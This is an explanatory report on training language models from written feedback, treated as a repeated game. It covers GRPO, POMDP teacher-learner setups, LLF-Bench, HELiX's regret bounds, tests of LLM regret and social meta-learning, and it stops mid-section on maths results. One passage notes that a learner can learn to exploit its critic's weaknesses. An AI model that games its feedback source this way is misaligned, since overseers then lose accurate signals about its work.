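# Learning from natural-language feedback as a repeated game in language model training

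## What it means to treat feedback as a repeated game

Learning from natural-language feedback is a way of training a language model in rounds. The model answers a question, receives a comment on its answer in ordinary words, and tries again. The approach is related to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a numerical score of what it did. The process can be described as a repeated game because two parties take turns over many rounds, but no established method has that name. The label covers several separate lines of work that use different mathematics, and it fits some of them much better than others. In this report, the *learner* is the model being trained, and the *critic* is whoever or whatever supplies the comments, which may be a person, another model, the learner itself or a program such as a compiler.

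### One exchange, and the number that could replace it

Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024), in *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, give the example of a student who adds 18 and 17 and gets 25. A teacher could mark the sum incorrect, give the right answer, or remark that the student forgot to carry the ten. If a language model in the student's place reads that remark and returns 35, then 25 is its *first answer* and 35 is its *revision*. The remark identifies the step that went wrong, so a model that learned from it might also do better on 26 + 38.

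From a 0/1 score, the learner would have learned that the answer is not 25, but very little else. It would have received the same 0 whether it dropped a carry, misread a digit, or added correctly and wrote the sum down wrong. Comments differ in how much more information they give. Following Sumers and colleagues, Hillier and colleagues divide them into evaluative comments, imperative comments, which name a better action, and descriptive comments, which add information about the task. A purely evaluative comment, such as "wrong", gives the learner hardly more information than the 0.

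Numbers are convenient because well-tested algorithms exist for turning them into better behaviour. A learner's *policy* is the probability it gives to each possible answer, given the text in front of it. Training changes the policy by adjusting the model's weights. A *scalar reward* is a single number that scores an answer, often 0 or 1. A reward of 0.6 might be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one, so algorithms work with the *advantage*, which is how much better an answer, or one token (a word or piece of a word) within it, did than some baseline. Training raises the probability of answers or tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The larger the advantage in either direction, the larger the change.

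Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the algorithm that recurs most often in this literature. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to avoid training a second model, typically about as large as the learner, just to estimate the baseline. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and lets their mean reward serve instead:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

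If one of four answers is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. With a single score per answer, every token in the answer receives the same advantage, even if nine good lines precede a bad tenth. If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards give the update no direction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that users of GRPO often draw many more samples per prompt than users of older methods because the signal comes entirely from comparing answers to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 per question. But more samples help only if some of them succeed, and a comment has the most to offer on problems where none do.

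*Distillation*, which also needs no reward, trains one model to match the probabilities that another, usually larger, model gives to each possible next token. *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a study of small storytelling models, compares this with learning from a teacher's written remarks and acknowledges that the remarks may be less computationally efficient. *Self-distillation* uses the same model in both roles. The model is run once with extra information in its prompt, such as a critic's comment, and once without it, and training moves the second set of probabilities towards the first.

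### Why a revision is not a replay

In game theory, the players in a repeated game play the same game, called the *stage game*, again and again. In their lecture slides *Repeated Games*, Leyton-Brown and Wright say that a full description must specify what the players see of each other's past moves, how much they remember, and how the payoffs from separate rounds combine. Usually, the players see the history and care about their total payoff, which often gives less weight to later rounds.

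The slides use the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who cooperate lose 1 each, two who defect lose 3 each, and a lone defector loses nothing while the other player loses 4. In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does. If the game goes on without a known last round, a player can threaten to defect forever after one betrayal. Compared with continued cooperation, betrayal then gains a player 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. If both players make this threat, they do better to cooperate as long as each gives the next round at least a third of the weight of the present one. The payoffs are the same in every round, so history matters here only because the players react to it.

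A conversation about one answer breaks that condition. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) show two commercial models receiving the comment "be concise" after each has given a long explanation. One summarises its explanation, while the other acknowledges the request but rewrites nothing. A long reply that was acceptable before the comment would be a failure after it, so the critic's words have changed what counts as a good move. A game in which moves can do this is a *stochastic game*, which Shapley introduced in 1953. It has several states, and the players' moves, together with chance, determine which state comes next. *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning* describes it as a repeated game with added states, or equivalently as a Markov decision process (the standard one-player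 model of reinforcement learning) with added players.

In the arithmetic example, the comment changes the learner's information but not the right answer, which is still 35. The critic knows something that the learner cannot see. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, model this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a one-player model in which the player sees only part of the state. The state at round *t* consists of the conversation so far and the teacher's private knowledge, such as a reference solution or test results. The learner sees only the conversation. Its answer joins the transcript, the teacher replies using both the transcript and the private knowledge, and that reply produces the next state. The dialogue stops at the first correct answer or at a fixed limit, and the learner receives one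 0/1 reward for the whole dialogue instead of payoffs that add up over the rounds.

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) defines the setting closest to literal repetition. In every round, the learner picks from the same set of actions and receives a comment from the same fixed source. The action also earns a reward, which the learner never sees. Only what the learner has found out carries over between rounds. Success is measured by regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. The setting has the repetition of a repeated game but no second player, because the source of comments has no aims and does not adapt. Xu and colleagues therefore compare their protocol to a bandit problem, whose textbook example is a gambler trying out slot machines with unknown odds.

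### Four kinds of critic

So the useful question about any of these methods is who, if anyone, is playing on the other side.

When feedback comes from a compiler, a set of unit tests, or the fixed source of comments in Xu and colleagues' protocol, the response depends on the answer and perhaps on chance, but nobody chooses it. The model being trained is then the only player making choices, and *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* notes that a stochastic game with only one such player is a Markov decision process. Game theory therefore adds nothing to reinforcement learning in these cases.

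A cooperative teacher with private knowledge tries to help the learner succeed, using information the learner lacks. The two 2026 papers on conversational training, both from Google DeepMind, use this kind of teacher. The teacher can be the same model as the learner, prompted with a reference solution and an instruction to guide the learner without giving the answer away. Klissarov and colleagues' automatic checks flagged a leak in 0.3% of cases on average. Cook and colleagues keep the teacher's policy fixed while they train the learner, so the teacher is part of the learner's environment and ordinary reinforcement learning again suffices.

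Game theory becomes useful when the teacher can choose how to teach. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) defines a game between a human and a robot in which both receive the same payoff but only the human knows what earns it. In the paper's example, the human makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and only the human knows θ.

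Suppose θ is 0.52. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that started with no idea of θ then has reason to think the human strongly prefers paperclips, and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the human instead gives up the 0.04 and makes one of each, and the robot takes this as a sign of near-indifference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's best action therefore depends on whether the robot is learning from it, which a single-player analysis would not show. The gain also depends on the robot interpreting the action as the human intended. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a one-player POMDP, but their result describes what the two could achieve if they coordinated perfectly beforehand, which a critic and a learner meeting for the first time have not done.

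The situation changes again when the critic is trained alongside the learner. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* is a mild example. It keeps retraining the judge on the learner's latest answers, with 10% older data mixed in, because an old judge may be unable to supervise a new learner. That judge gives scores rather than comments and is trained only for accuracy, but each side already faces a counterpart that has changed since the last update. If the critic also has its own reward, we need to ask what behaviour that reward encourages and whether the two sides settle into stable behaviour. These are questions about equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing its behaviour alone, and they don't arise in a theory of a single learner in a fixed environment.

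Finally, people have interests of their own. A user may want praise for an argument more than correction of it, and a paid rater may want to finish early. In the psychology review *Decision-Making in Repeated Games*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort repeated games by how far the players' interests agree. In conflict games one side's gain is the other's loss, in coordination games both win or lose together, and mixed-motive games lie in between. The cooperative teacher plays a coordination game, while a trained critic can be in any of the three, depending on its reward. A person giving feedback is usually in a mixed-motive game, and if the same person returns day after day to a system that remembers them, it is fair to call the interaction a repeated game in the strict sense.

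The folk theorem, the central result on repeated games, applies, as Leyton-Brown and Wright state it, to a game repeated forever in which players care about their average payoff. Any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least the payoff that the others cannot prevent them from getting. Honest and careful feedback may well be one of those outcomes, but so may many worse arrangements, and the theorem does not determine which one will occur.

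These papers do not share a common framework. Xu and colleagues use a bandit, the two DeepMind papers use a POMDP, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a two-player game. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) alternates between improving a student and improving a version of the student that reads the feedback, but it treats this as statistical inference and defines no players.

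### Two kinds of round

The word "round" can mean two things, which causes real confusion. A *conversation round* is one answer by the learner and one comment by the critic, with the weights unchanged. A *training round* is one cycle of collecting answers and feedback and then updating the weights. Cook and colleagues nest conversation rounds inside training rounds. For each problem, they run a group of separate dialogues, each with several conversation rounds, score every dialogue 0 or 1, and make one GRPO update that favours the dialogues that ended well.

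Between rounds of a conversation, the transcript persists, but whatever the learner picked up from it is lost when the dialogue ends. Between training rounds, the weights persist, and the transcripts need not. A model can therefore correct itself fluently in one conversation and make the same mistake in the next, or it can get better at first answers while still failing to use feedback. Strategic adaptation also happens across training rounds, where a critic can learn to exploit a learner's weaknesses, or the learner can learn to exploit the critic's. Within a dialogue, both policies are fixed, however responsive they look.

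Rising accuracy over conversation rounds is also weaker evidence of learning from feedback than it seems. A learner that solves a problem 20% of the time will succeed 67% of the time without using any feedback if it gets five independent attempts and a checker stops it at the first success. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) compared feedback with unguided retries and found that improvement over several rounds often did not show that the learner had used the feedback. Comments that a model wrote for itself added little beyond trying again, while the strongest outside teachers produced substantially larger gains. Claims about learning from comments in conversation need unguided retries as a baseline, which many of them lack.

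### Ancestry

Learning from a partner's replies predates current language models. *Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, 2016) built ten kinds of supervision around simple stories and questions about films. In one example, a learner is told that John moved to the bathroom and is asked where he is. If it answers "hallway", the teacher might reply with a bare "No", the correct answer, a hint ("they are upstairs"), or the fact the learner overlooked. Weston kept the reward separate from the words because a model that knows no language cannot tell that "yes" is better than "no". In some conditions, one model learned to answer correctly without any reward, by predicting the teacher's next reply. The teacher's lines came from templates, and the answers in the training data came from a fixed policy that was right 50%, 10% or 1% of the time. Weston states that this was not reinforcement learning.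 Under the classification above, his teacher was an environment.

*Listen, Interact and Talk* (Zhang, Yu and Xu, 2017) let the learner act. The learner looked at an image, heard a question such as "what is on the east", and composed a reply, and the teacher responded with a sentence and a positive or negative reward. Training combined imitation of the teacher's sentences with reinforcement from the reward, because neither was enough alone. A learner that only imitates repeats the teacher's "yes" and "you" where it should say something else. If it has only the reward to learn from and cannot yet speak, it almost never produces a sentence that earns one. Pretrained models have since removed most of this second problem.

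Hadfield-Menell and colleagues came from robotics, and their paper contains no language model. They criticized inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from their actions by assuming they act efficiently. They point out that someone who simply makes coffee efficiently is a worse teacher than someone who explains the steps, shows where the spare supplies are and warns about leaving the pot on the hot plate. Earlier models of robot assistance had treated the person as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead modeled the person as a second decision-maker with a stake in what the robot learns, which gives the person a reason to teach.

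## How much faster words can teach than scores

Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues (2023), in *LLF-Bench*, divided comments more finely than Hillier and colleagues did, into five kinds, drawing on education research. They called the general problem Learning from Language Feedback, or LLF, and built eight sets of tasks to test it, including writing poems with a fixed number of syllables, recommending films, and finding a treasure in a network of rooms. In the treasure hunt, the five kinds might look like this:

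| Kind of comment | What it contains | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in words | how well the last action did | "You have not reached the treasure." |
| Hindsight positive | why a past action was good | "Going east was right, because it brought you closer." |
| Hindsight negative | why a past action was bad | "Going north was a mistake, because it took you further away." |
| Future positive | an action worth taking | "Try the south door next." |
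| Future negative | an action to avoid | "Do not take the west door." |

By default, a task supplies every kind of feedback it supports. It also computes an ordinary reward, but only for researchers to score the learner, which is not supposed to see it. A program generates the comments by filling in templates, and it has a good deal of information about the task. In a simulated household called ALFWorld, for instance, it works from an optimal sequence of actions. Richer comments speed up learning here because the program already has information the learner needs, and a theory of LLF has to measure how quickly the learner can extract it.

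### A reward the learner never sees

The bandit-like protocol of Xu and colleagues is such a theory. In round *t*, the learner's action is A_t, the comment O_t comes from a distribution f\*(A_t), and the hidden reward r\*(A_t) lies between 0 and 1. If R_max is the reward of the best action, the learner's regret after T rounds is

Regret(T) = the sum over all T rounds of (R_max − E[r\*(A_t)])

where E is the average over chance. If the best answer is worth 1 and the learner keeps giving one worth 0.6, its regret grows by 0.4 in every round. The total for a *no-regret* learner grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

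Nobody could learn to maximise a hidden reward from comments that had no connection to it. Xu and colleagues supply the connection through *hypotheses*. A hypothesis, written η, is a piece of text that describes the problem fully enough to determine both the reward for every action and the comments the critic might make on it. In film recommendation, it might describe a user who enjoys fantasy films from this century. One hypothesis in the set, η\*, is true, and the learner does not know which. The theory then needs three assumptions:

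1. The learner knows the reward mapping η ↦ r_η. Given any hypothesis, it can work out what each action would earn if that hypothesis were true. It does not need to know how the critic chooses its words.
2. The learner has a *hypothesis verifier*, a loss ℓ(a, o, η) between 0 and 1. The loss is 0 if hypothesis η is consistent with comment o on action a, and positive if it is not.
3. The feedback is unbiased. For every action a and hypothesis η, η ∈ argmin over η′ of E[ℓ(a, O, η′)] when the comments O come from f_η(a). Single comments may mislead, but on average no rival fits the comments better than the hypothesis that produced them.

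The verifier is much weaker than one that could identify right answers. Xu and colleagues compare it to a set of unit tests, because passing shows only that nothing has gone wrong so far. In their example, the learner calls heads or tails on a coin whose probability of heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and the critic replies "match" or "miss". The verifier gives a hypothesis a loss of 1 if the reply would have been impossible under it, and 0 otherwise. If the learner calls heads and the reply is "match", the coin must be able to land heads, so the verifier rejects the hypothesis that the probability is 0. It gives 0.1 and 0.5 the same loss of 0.

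If the reply to "heads" had been "miss", the verifier would have rejected none of the three coins, since all of them can land tails. Xu and colleagues imagine a critic who adds that the guess was too optimistic and that the coin seems tail-heavy. A verifier that could interpret this remark would also treat it as evidence against the fair coin, even though the result of the toss was the same.

### How much the comments leave open

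Suppose the learner has tried several actions and read the comments on them. Trying another action can teach it something if two hypotheses fit everything so far but predict different rewards for that action. Otherwise, the learner can already predict the reward. The *transfer eluder dimension* is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which the comments on the earlier actions never determine the reward of the next one. A small dimension means a few comments are enough to predict the reward of any action.

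The exact definition uses a tolerance ε. An action a is *dependent* on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if every pair of hypotheses η and η′ that satisfies

Σᵢ ( E[ℓ(aᵢ, O, η)] − lowest achievable expected loss on aᵢ ) ≤ ε², with comments O drawn from f_η′(aᵢ),

also satisfies |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε. The sum measures how badly η would fit the comments if η′ were true. Any other action is *independent*. The dimension, dim_TE, is the length of the longest sequence in which each action is independent of all those before it, using ε or some larger tolerance throughout. Russo and Van Roy's eluder dimension, from 2013, does the same job for learners that observe rewards and use them to predict other rewards. The transfer version goes from comments to rewards. If the comments are random text, it is infinite.

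Xu and colleagues work this out for a hidden chain of reasoning. The learner must produce L steps in the right order, choosing each from S possible steps, and earns a reward of 1 only if the whole chain is correct. With 10 possible steps and a chain of length 5, the orders of difficulty are:

| What the critic gives | Order of the dimension | S = 10, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole chain is correct | S^L | 100,000 |
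| The position of the first wrong step | S × L | 50 |
| A correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The whole correct chain | 1 | 1 |

These figures are orders of growth, but the exact counts of attempts in this case follow the same pattern. With only a score, the learner can do no better than try the chains one at a time, which takes about 50,000 attempts on average if all chains are equally likely. If the critic gives the position of the first error, each failure eliminates one step at one known position. There are nine wrong steps at each of five positions, so the learner succeeds by the 46th attempt. With corrections it needs at most six attempts, and with a demonstration it needs two.

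The gap widens quickly as the chain gets longer. For ten steps, the score-only figure rises to ten billion, while the figure when feedback gives the position of the first error rises only to 100.

How much it helps to locate an error also depends on how many alternatives there are to the wrong part. In a second example, the answer is a string of L zeros and ones, and the critic marks each digit right or wrong. The learner can flip the wrong digits, so the dimension is 1. Learning from the score alone takes on the order of 2^L attempts, or about a million when L is 20.

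Xu and colleagues match the four rows of the reasoning example, in order, to LLF-Bench's reward, hindsight negative, hindsight positive and future positive feedback. The third match is odd because hindsight positive feedback explains why something the learner did was good, whereas a correction gives a step the learner should have taken. Their table also calls the correction a "suggestion". The ranking does not depend on these labels.

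The example also favors demonstrations because the problem never changes. A learner that copies the correct chain has nothing left to learn, even if it could not solve a similar problem. Xu and colleagues sketch an extension in which each round brings a new context, and say that their analysis carries over. But the figures above are for one fixed problem, so they do not show that a demonstration teaches more than a correction when the aim is to do better on the next problem.

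### When comments are no worse than scores

A long comment can still be useless, so learning from words is not always easier than learning from rewards. Xu and colleagues prove that it is no harder when the feedback is *discriminative*. This means that there is some constant C such that, for the true hypothesis η, every rival η′ and every action a,

|r_η(a) − r_η′(a)|² ≤ C × ( E[ℓ(a, O, η′)] − lowest achievable expected loss on a )

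Feedback is discriminative if, whenever a false hypothesis gets an action's reward wrong, the comments on that action count against the hypothesis on average, and count more heavily the larger the error. With such feedback, the transfer eluder dimension, calculated with the loss multiplied by C, is no larger than the ordinary eluder dimension for the same problem (Proposition 1).

The proof relies on discriminative feedback, which guarantees that if the comments on a set of actions cannot separate two hypotheses, the rewards of those actions cannot either. So any sequence of actions that keeps surprising a learner that reads comments would also keep surprising a learner that sees rewards.

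Comments that include the score meet the condition of Proposition 1, provided the verifier can recover the score from them. Demonstrations and comparisons between two answers generally do not, because a critic can name the best answer without revealing any answer's score. Such feedback may still be very useful, but the proposition does not cover it.

Cheng and colleagues had already made a rougher argument for the same conclusion. If a learner can tell from its instructions and observations whether it has succeeded, it can ignore the comments, score itself 0 or 1, and use ordinary reinforcement learning, though they expected this to be inefficient. Both arguments are about how hard the problem is in principle, so a particular language model could still do worse with comments than with scores.

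### HELiX

Xu and colleagues also give an algorithm, HELiX (Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration). Its first action is random. In each later round, it averages the verifier's loss for each hypothesis over all the comments so far and eliminates any hypothesis whose average is more than a small margin above the lowest. If one action is the best under every remaining hypothesis, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest reward predicted by any remaining hypothesis.

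The last step follows the principle of optimism used by UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithms for bandits. The learner earns a high reward if the optimistic prediction is right, and if it is wrong, the next comment should help rule out the hypothesis behind it.

The coin game shows why the consensus check is useful. Tails is at least as good a call as heads for all three coins, so after its random first call HELiX can call tails every time without learning which coin it has. The check matters even more when a critic names the best action but says nothing about rewards. A purely optimistic learner could keep testing hypotheses that predict a higher reward elsewhere, while HELiX stops testing once every remaining hypothesis recommends the same action. Later feedback cannot undo this consensus, because it can only remove hypotheses.

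Under the three assumptions, the regret of HELiX is at most of order

T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √dim_TE

ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors. N is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart.

The exponent 3/4 comes from β, the amount by which a hypothesis's total loss may exceed the lowest total before HELiX discards it. The main term in the proof is of order √(dim_TE × β × T). If the learner knows only that each loss lies between 0 and 1, chance can raise the true hypothesis's total loss about √T above the lowest, so β has to be about that large. Substituting √T for β gives T^(3/4).

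Some losses give lower regret. Suppose the learner can extract a noisy estimate of the reward from each comment, and the loss is the squared difference between this estimate and the reward the hypothesis predicts. Then β hardly needs to grow with T, and the regret falls to order √T, the usual rate for bandits that observe their rewards. Ignoring all other factors, T^(3/4) after 10,000 rounds is 1,000, or 0.1 per round, while √T is 100, or 0.01 per round.

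The main term of the bound scales with the square root of the dimension, so reducing the dimension from 100,000 to 50 improves that term by a factor of about 45. This is much less than one might expect from the table of difficulties.

A small dimension guarantees fast learning, but learning can also be fast when the dimension is large, because the dimension does not give a lower bound on regret. Xu and colleagues give the example of a critic who reveals the best action in a problem where the rewards could be anything. The dimension is infinite because the learner never finds out the rewards of the other actions, but HELiX still solves the problem in one step. They leave open how to define a measure that also gives a lower bound.

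### Battleship and Minesweeper

No language model can search through every possible hypothesis, so the working version of HELiX approximates most of the algorithm with prompts. In each round, the model writes a few hypotheses meant to fit the history and proposes an action for each. It then scores every action under every hypothesis. If one action scores highest under all of them, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest single score. Xu and colleagues use no separate verifier and rely on the model not to propose hypotheses that contradict earlier comments.

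They tested this on two games using Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a 2024 model that newer ones have long surpassed. In Battleship, the learner had 20 shots to find and sink three hidden ships. It saw whether each shot hit, what kind of ship it hit, and a map of earlier shots. In Minesweeper, the learner had 20 turns to uncover the safe squares on a grid. The baseline was an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, in which the model reasons to one hypothesis and one action.

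HELiX earned more hidden reward than the baseline in both games and did better than a version without the consensus check. Xu and colleagues conclude that an ordinary prompt does not explore reliably. The result supports this, but HELiX used 4.02 times as many tokens as the baseline in Battleship and 3.73 times as many in Minesweeper. Some of the improvement may have come from considering three options per turn, so a baseline that used as many tokens would have been a fairer comparison.

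A transcript in the paper shows how loose the approximation can be. The paper describes Battleship with ships of five, four and three cells, but one of the model's hypotheses involves a two-cell ship. Unless the transcript comes from another version of the game, that hypothesis was false from the start. The model still gave a score of 1.0 to the shot that fitted it, because its instructions were to score how well each action matched the hypothesis.

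Since the model proposes each action to suit a particular hypothesis, many scores will be close to 1. HELiX breaks ties in favour of whatever the model wrote first, so its optimistic step may often return the model's first suggestion, much as an ordinary prompt would. One variant, which performed significantly better than the other versions, subtracts the average score of some random actions. This penalises vague hypotheses under which every action scores well.

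Xu and colleagues also checked 10 Battleship games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the model's candidates in about 96% of steps. This is encouraging, but the check covers only one consequence of unbiased feedback, in a game where a program reports hits and misses correctly. Neither game involved a critic explaining a mistake, so the experiments provide little evidence about comments like the one about carrying the ten.

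The games also go beyond the theory, which assumes that the environment does not change. In the theory, a learner that has found the best action should repeat it forever, but in Battleship firing at the same cell twice gains nothing. The theory covers learning within a context window, with fixed weights, and not the training methods in later sections. If the model's estimates of reward under each hypothesis can be wrong by up to δ, the regret bound grows by an amount proportional to δ in every round. Verifier errors that do not average out also cause lasting regret.

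### Do language models keep their regret low?

Xu and colleagues suspect that just prompting a model with its history amounts to picking one plausible hypothesis and acting on it. Such a *greedy* learner can settle on a mediocre action without ever learning that another is better. They conjecture that it has no general guarantee of low regret.

Experiments on ordinary bandits give similar results. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Google's open model Gemma2 27B reasoned correctly about how to solve the task 87% of the time, but in 58% of those cases it then took the greedy action. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning lowered the regret of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions. That training used the reward, which an LLF learner never sees.

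Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, gave models an easier task and obtained better results. After every round, they told the model what each possible action would have earned or lost, so it did not need to explore. They compared the model's total with that of the best single action in hindsight. They tested GPT-4 and several other models on changing sequences of losses, and on repeated games in which each player saw its own past payoffs but not the payoff table. The games included six standard ones, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 100 random ones with three or four players.

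In most of the games, regret was lower than that of standard no-regret algorithms. In most cases it also grew more slowly than the number of rounds, T, though sometimes only slightly. Over 500 rounds of random losses, with a summary in place of the full history, GPT-4o's regret grew roughly as T^0.85, compared with T^0.6 for *follow the regularised leader*. This standard algorithm favours actions with low past losses but keeps some probability on the others.

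Regret can be a poor measure of how well someone plays a repeated game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, two players who always cooperate lose 1 each per round. Either player would have lost nothing by always defecting while the other cooperated, so each has a regret of 1 per round. Yet if both had always defected, each would have lost 3 per round. The regret calculation holds the other player's moves fixed, so it ignores how that player would have reacted to defection.

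If every player has low regret, their average play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player could gain by committing to one fixed action throughout. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this equilibrium is mutual defection. So a critic and a learner could both keep their regret low without arriving at honest feedback.

Park and colleagues also found simple cases where the models failed. In one, an adversary waited for GPT-4 to choose its probabilities for two actions, then assigned a loss of 10 to the more likely action and 0 to the other. A player that always commits fully to one action loses 10 every round. The better of the two actions would have lost at most 5 per round on average, because their losses add up to 10, so the player's regret is at least 5 per round. Splitting the probability evenly avoids this. For both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, the statistical tests could not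 rule out regret that grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The models also failed on a noisy alternating sequence, although GPT-4 had easily handled a regular one by spotting the pattern. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

Being predictable is a more general weakness that better prediction does not fix. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) studies players that predict an opponent's next move and then choose the best reply. When the opponent's moves come from the distribution the model was trained on, perfect predictions lead to no expected regret. But an adversarial opponent can exploit any rule that always picks the single best reply.

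Adding some randomness to the reply helps only if the predictions are suitable. Mohri and colleagues prove that if a model can use the entire history, its predictions can always be made suitable with a negligible change. This is impossible in general for a model that sees only a limited window of recent moves, although a longer window restores a guarantee. Language models have limited context windows, so the result could matter in very long interactions.

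### Training on regret

Another option is to train the model to have low regret. Park and colleagues proposed doing this with a *regret loss*. The model plays through many sampled sequences of losses, and training reduces the regret it accumulates, without needing labels for the right action at each step. In their experiments, Transformers trained this way achieved sublinear regret on the two kinds of sequence where GPT-4 had failed. Park and colleagues also proved that, for a model with a single attention layer and a simplified set of choices, minimising this loss can produce the follow-the-regularised-leader algorithm.

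Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, extended the analysis to models that assign probabilities to a list of actions. They found a setting of the weights at which the regret loss has zero gradient and the model computes

probabilities = softmax(−k × total past loss of each action)

with k of order 1/√T. Softmax turns the totals into probabilities, so actions that have lost less get more weight. This is a known no-regret rule called smoothed fictitious play.

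They also introduced a loss based on *swap regret*, which measures how much better a player would have done by replacing one action with another every time it was used, such as playing B whenever it had played A. If all players have low swap regret, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium, which is harder to improve on than a coarse correlated equilibrium. A zero gradient shows that training could stop at these solutions, but not that it will reach them, and a single attention layer is much simpler than a language model.

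The evidence for full-sized models is thinner. Park and Ozdaglar report that a 2025 follow-up used regret-based signals in post-training and that models adapted successfully in single-agent environments. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) describes a first attempt to use regret in a game with an opponent. A poker solver calculates how much better or worse each action is than the current mixed strategy, and training turns that difference into a reward for each step. The method requires a solver that can evaluate every option in the game, and a critic commenting on an essay has no such solver.

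## Teaching a model to use feedback during a conversation

Regret-based training requires a way to calculate the reward each option would have produced. In maths and programming, a program can usually check only the final answer. The two Google DeepMind studies of conversations with a teacher train models using little more than this check.

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* gives a reason to train the learner instead of looking for a better teacher. It tested thirteen open models in both roles. Across four sets of tasks, the choice of learner explained 77% to 97% of the variation in improvement, while the choice of teacher explained 1% to 12%. The models ranged from 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, so some of the learner's effect probably reflects general ability. But improving over a conversation was a different skill from solving problems alone. On three of the four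 sets, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of Google's much smaller Gemma 4 31B, but Gemma usually gained more over ten attempts and finished ahead.

### What each side sees

In the POMDP described earlier, only the teacher sees the private knowledge. If c_t is the conversation so far, k_t is the private knowledge, and π_S and π_T are the policies of the learner and the teacher, round *t* goes as follows:

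answer: a_t ~ π_S( · | c_t)

comment: u_t+1 ~ π_T( · | c_t, a_t, k_t)

next conversation: c_t+1 = (c_t, a_t, u_t+1)

In a board game, the rules determine the next position. Here, the teacher's policy largely determines the next state of the conversation, because the teacher's comment is the only part of it that the learner did not write. Changing the teacher therefore changes the environment, and a learner that does well with one teacher might not do well with another.

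The private knowledge can stay the same throughout, like a reference solution, or depend on the learner's latest answer, like test results. In the second case, the teacher has no private knowledge until the learner gives an answer. Cook and colleagues point out that *k* could also stand for the missing details of a vague request, or for whatever a human user knows and the model does not.

The reward comes at the end because a program can check a final answer but cannot easily determine whether one wrong answer is closer to correct than another. Cook and colleagues suggest that the teacher could score progress in every round, but they leave this and most of the problem of dividing credit among rounds for later work. They discount the reward by a factor of 0.7 per round. A reward of 1 for success in the fourth round counts as 0.7³, or about 0.34, in the first round's return, so training favors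 finishing early.

Conversations also make hard problems usable for training. GRPO gets no learning signal from eight single attempts that all fail, but if hints help two of eight dialogues succeed, it can reinforce those two.

### The two loops

Cook and colleagues call their method social meta-learning, after a term for the way children learn to learn from other people. Its conversation rounds and training rounds form two nested loops:

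1. Take a problem with a checkable answer, and give the teacher its private knowledge.
2. Run eight separate dialogues about the problem with the weights fixed. In each one:
   - the learner answers;
   - a program checks the answer, and the dialogue ends if the answer is correct or the rounds have run out;
   - otherwise, the teacher comments and the learner tries again.
3. Score each dialogue, and change the learner's weights to make the successful ones more likely.
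4. Return to step 1 with another problem.

Step 2 contains the inner loop, in which the learner can learn only by reading the conversation. The other steps form the outer loop, which changes the weights. Klissarov and colleagues use the same nested structure in their method, Reinforcement Learning with Language Feedback (RL2F).

Meta-learning means learning to learn. Training, the outer loop, reinforces whatever the learner did to turn comments into correct answers. If the same habits help on other problems, training has improved how the model learns during a conversation, which is the inner loop. Many older meta-learning methods also updated weights in the inner loop, so the outer loop had to calculate how its own changes would affect those updates. Language models can already learn from text in their context window, so that calculation is unnecessary. Klissarov and colleagues compare their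 method to RL², a 2016 technique that uses reinforcement learning to train a network to behave like a learning algorithm even when its weights are fixed.

The most direct evidence for this claim comes from Cook and colleagues, who measured the probability a model assigned to the correct answer after each of the teacher's comments. This probability rose steadily over the conversation for a model trained on successful ten-round dialogues, but showed no clear trend for the untrained model. Training on successful dialogues matches the supervised version of their method, so the measurement does not show how the reinforcement learning version behaves.

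### Results in mathematics

Cook and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on 2,000 Olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection and kept 500 others for testing. Training dialogues lasted up to four rounds and test dialogues up to ten. The teacher could be a frozen copy of the learner or a stronger model.

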